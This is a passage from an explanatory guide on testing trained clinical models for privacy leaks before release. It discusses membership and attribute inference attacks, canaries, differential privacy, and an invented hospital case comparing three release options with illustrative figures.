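The computation needed for full coverage grows quickly. Five types of attack at four strengths, with five random seeds and three checkpoints, make 300 tests, and some require dozens of shadow models. Using fewer seeds makes the results less certain, and testing fewer strengths could hide the point at which a defence fails. It usually makes sense to run the tests that need little computation on every checkpoint and save the demanding ones for the release version, though the hospital may then not know when a problem first arose.

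Testing also uses up data that could have made the model more accurate. DARE UK recommends that staff hold back some patients' records and never give them to the researchers, so that attacks can be tested on patients known not to be in the training data. Showing with 95% confidence that an attack's false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such patients, even if the attack wrongly flags none of them, and a country may have fewer than 3,000 patients with a rare disease.

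A fixed attack gives figures that can be compared across suppliers, while an adaptive attack, which is designed for one defence, gives a better estimate of that defence's weakness. An evaluation can include both, as RobustBench does. If the budget allows only one, a hospital deciding whether to release a particular model should choose the adaptive attack, because comparing suppliers is of little use if the measured risk is badly wrong.

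### A hospital decides whether to release a model

Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)*, describe interviews with 14 British and 6 international research environments, none of which had a mature process for checking trained models before release. The example below applies DARE UK's recommendations and the criteria above to an invented case.

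Researchers want to release a model that predicts whether a cancer drug will work. The hospital has 12,000 suitable patients. Staff set 3,000 aside, keeping each patient's records together, and the researchers train the model on the other 9,000. Before anyone runs an attack, the data committee agrees to test the claim that an outsider can't tell whose records were in the training data. It also agrees on how much exposure it will accept, so that it can't change the limit after a disappointing result.

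Staff then run DARE UK's simpler checks. They read the training code, confirm that the model file is in a format they can inspect, and compare the model's size with that of the data. Some models, such as support vector machines, need copies of training records to work, and anyone with the model can read those records without an attack.

The committee considers publishing the ordinary model, publishing a version trained with differential privacy (*ε* = 2 for each patient), or keeping the ordinary model on a secure server that returns only "likely to work" or "unlikely to work" to registered doctors. Staff retrain copies of each model with 500 canaries, which are planted records that resemble very unusual patients. Every number in the table is illustrative.

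| What the profile reports | Publish the ordinary model | Publish the private model | Ordinary model on a secure server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Weights | Weights | 100 queries per patient |
| Average attack score (AUC) | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Training patients found at 0.1% false positives | 108 of 9,000 (1.2%) | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 45 of 9,000 (0.5%) |
| Canaries found at 0.1% false positives, with 95% interval | 45% (41 to 49%) | 0.4% (0.05 to 1.4%) | 12% (9 to 15%) |
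| Canaries found as the attack gets stronger | 20%, 39%, 45% (16, 64, 256 shadow models) | 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.4% (16, 64, 256 shadow models) | 3%, 8%, 12% (1, 10, 100 queries) |
| Proved limit for any patient at 0.1% false positives | None | 0.74% | None |
| Attribute inference ratio | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Correct predictions, all patients | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Correct predictions, rare cancers | 72% | 58% | 72% |
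| Yearly running cost to the hospital | None | None | £30,000 |
| Can the hospital withdraw it? | No | No | Yes |

The attribute inference ratio comes from DARE UK. Testers hide one entry in a patient's record, such as blood pressure, and use the model to guess it. They divide the share of correct guesses for training patients by the share for other patients. A ratio of 1 means the model reveals no more about its training patients than about anyone else, and a higher ratio suggests it has memorised some of their records.

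If the hospital's only rule were to release any model with an attack AUC below 0.6, all three options would pass. The committee would probably release the ordinary model, which is at least as accurate as the other two and costs nothing to run.

The rest of the profile makes that a poor choice. If one candidate in a hundred was in the training data, about 11% of the typical patients the attacker identified as members would actually be members. For patients as unusual as the canaries, about 82% would be, assuming the false positive rate was the same for unusual patients who weren't in the training data. A correct identification reveals a cancer diagnosis, and the hospital couldn't take the model back.

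If the researchers need to share the weights openly, the private model is the only defensible option of the three. Its proved limit covers every patient if the program is correct and nobody can predict its random noise. DARE UK recommends that staff, not researchers, choose the random seed. But the private model is right for only 58% of patients with rare cancers, so the hospital should advise doctors not to use it for these patients.

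If the purpose is to help doctors at other hospitals, the secure server may be better, because it keeps accuracy for rare cancers. Its risk is harder to judge. The attack was still improving at 100 queries, so protection depends on a query limit that users might get around by sharing accounts. DARE UK recommends that an outside party test such limits. If the committee accepts that 12% of the most unusual patients might be exposed to a registered doctor who broke the rules, it could approve the server for a year, subject to that test and a contract that forbids attacks.

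That approval would cover only the server. If the researchers later asked to publish the same weights, the attacker's access would change, so the first column would apply and 45% of the canaries would be exposed instead of 12%.
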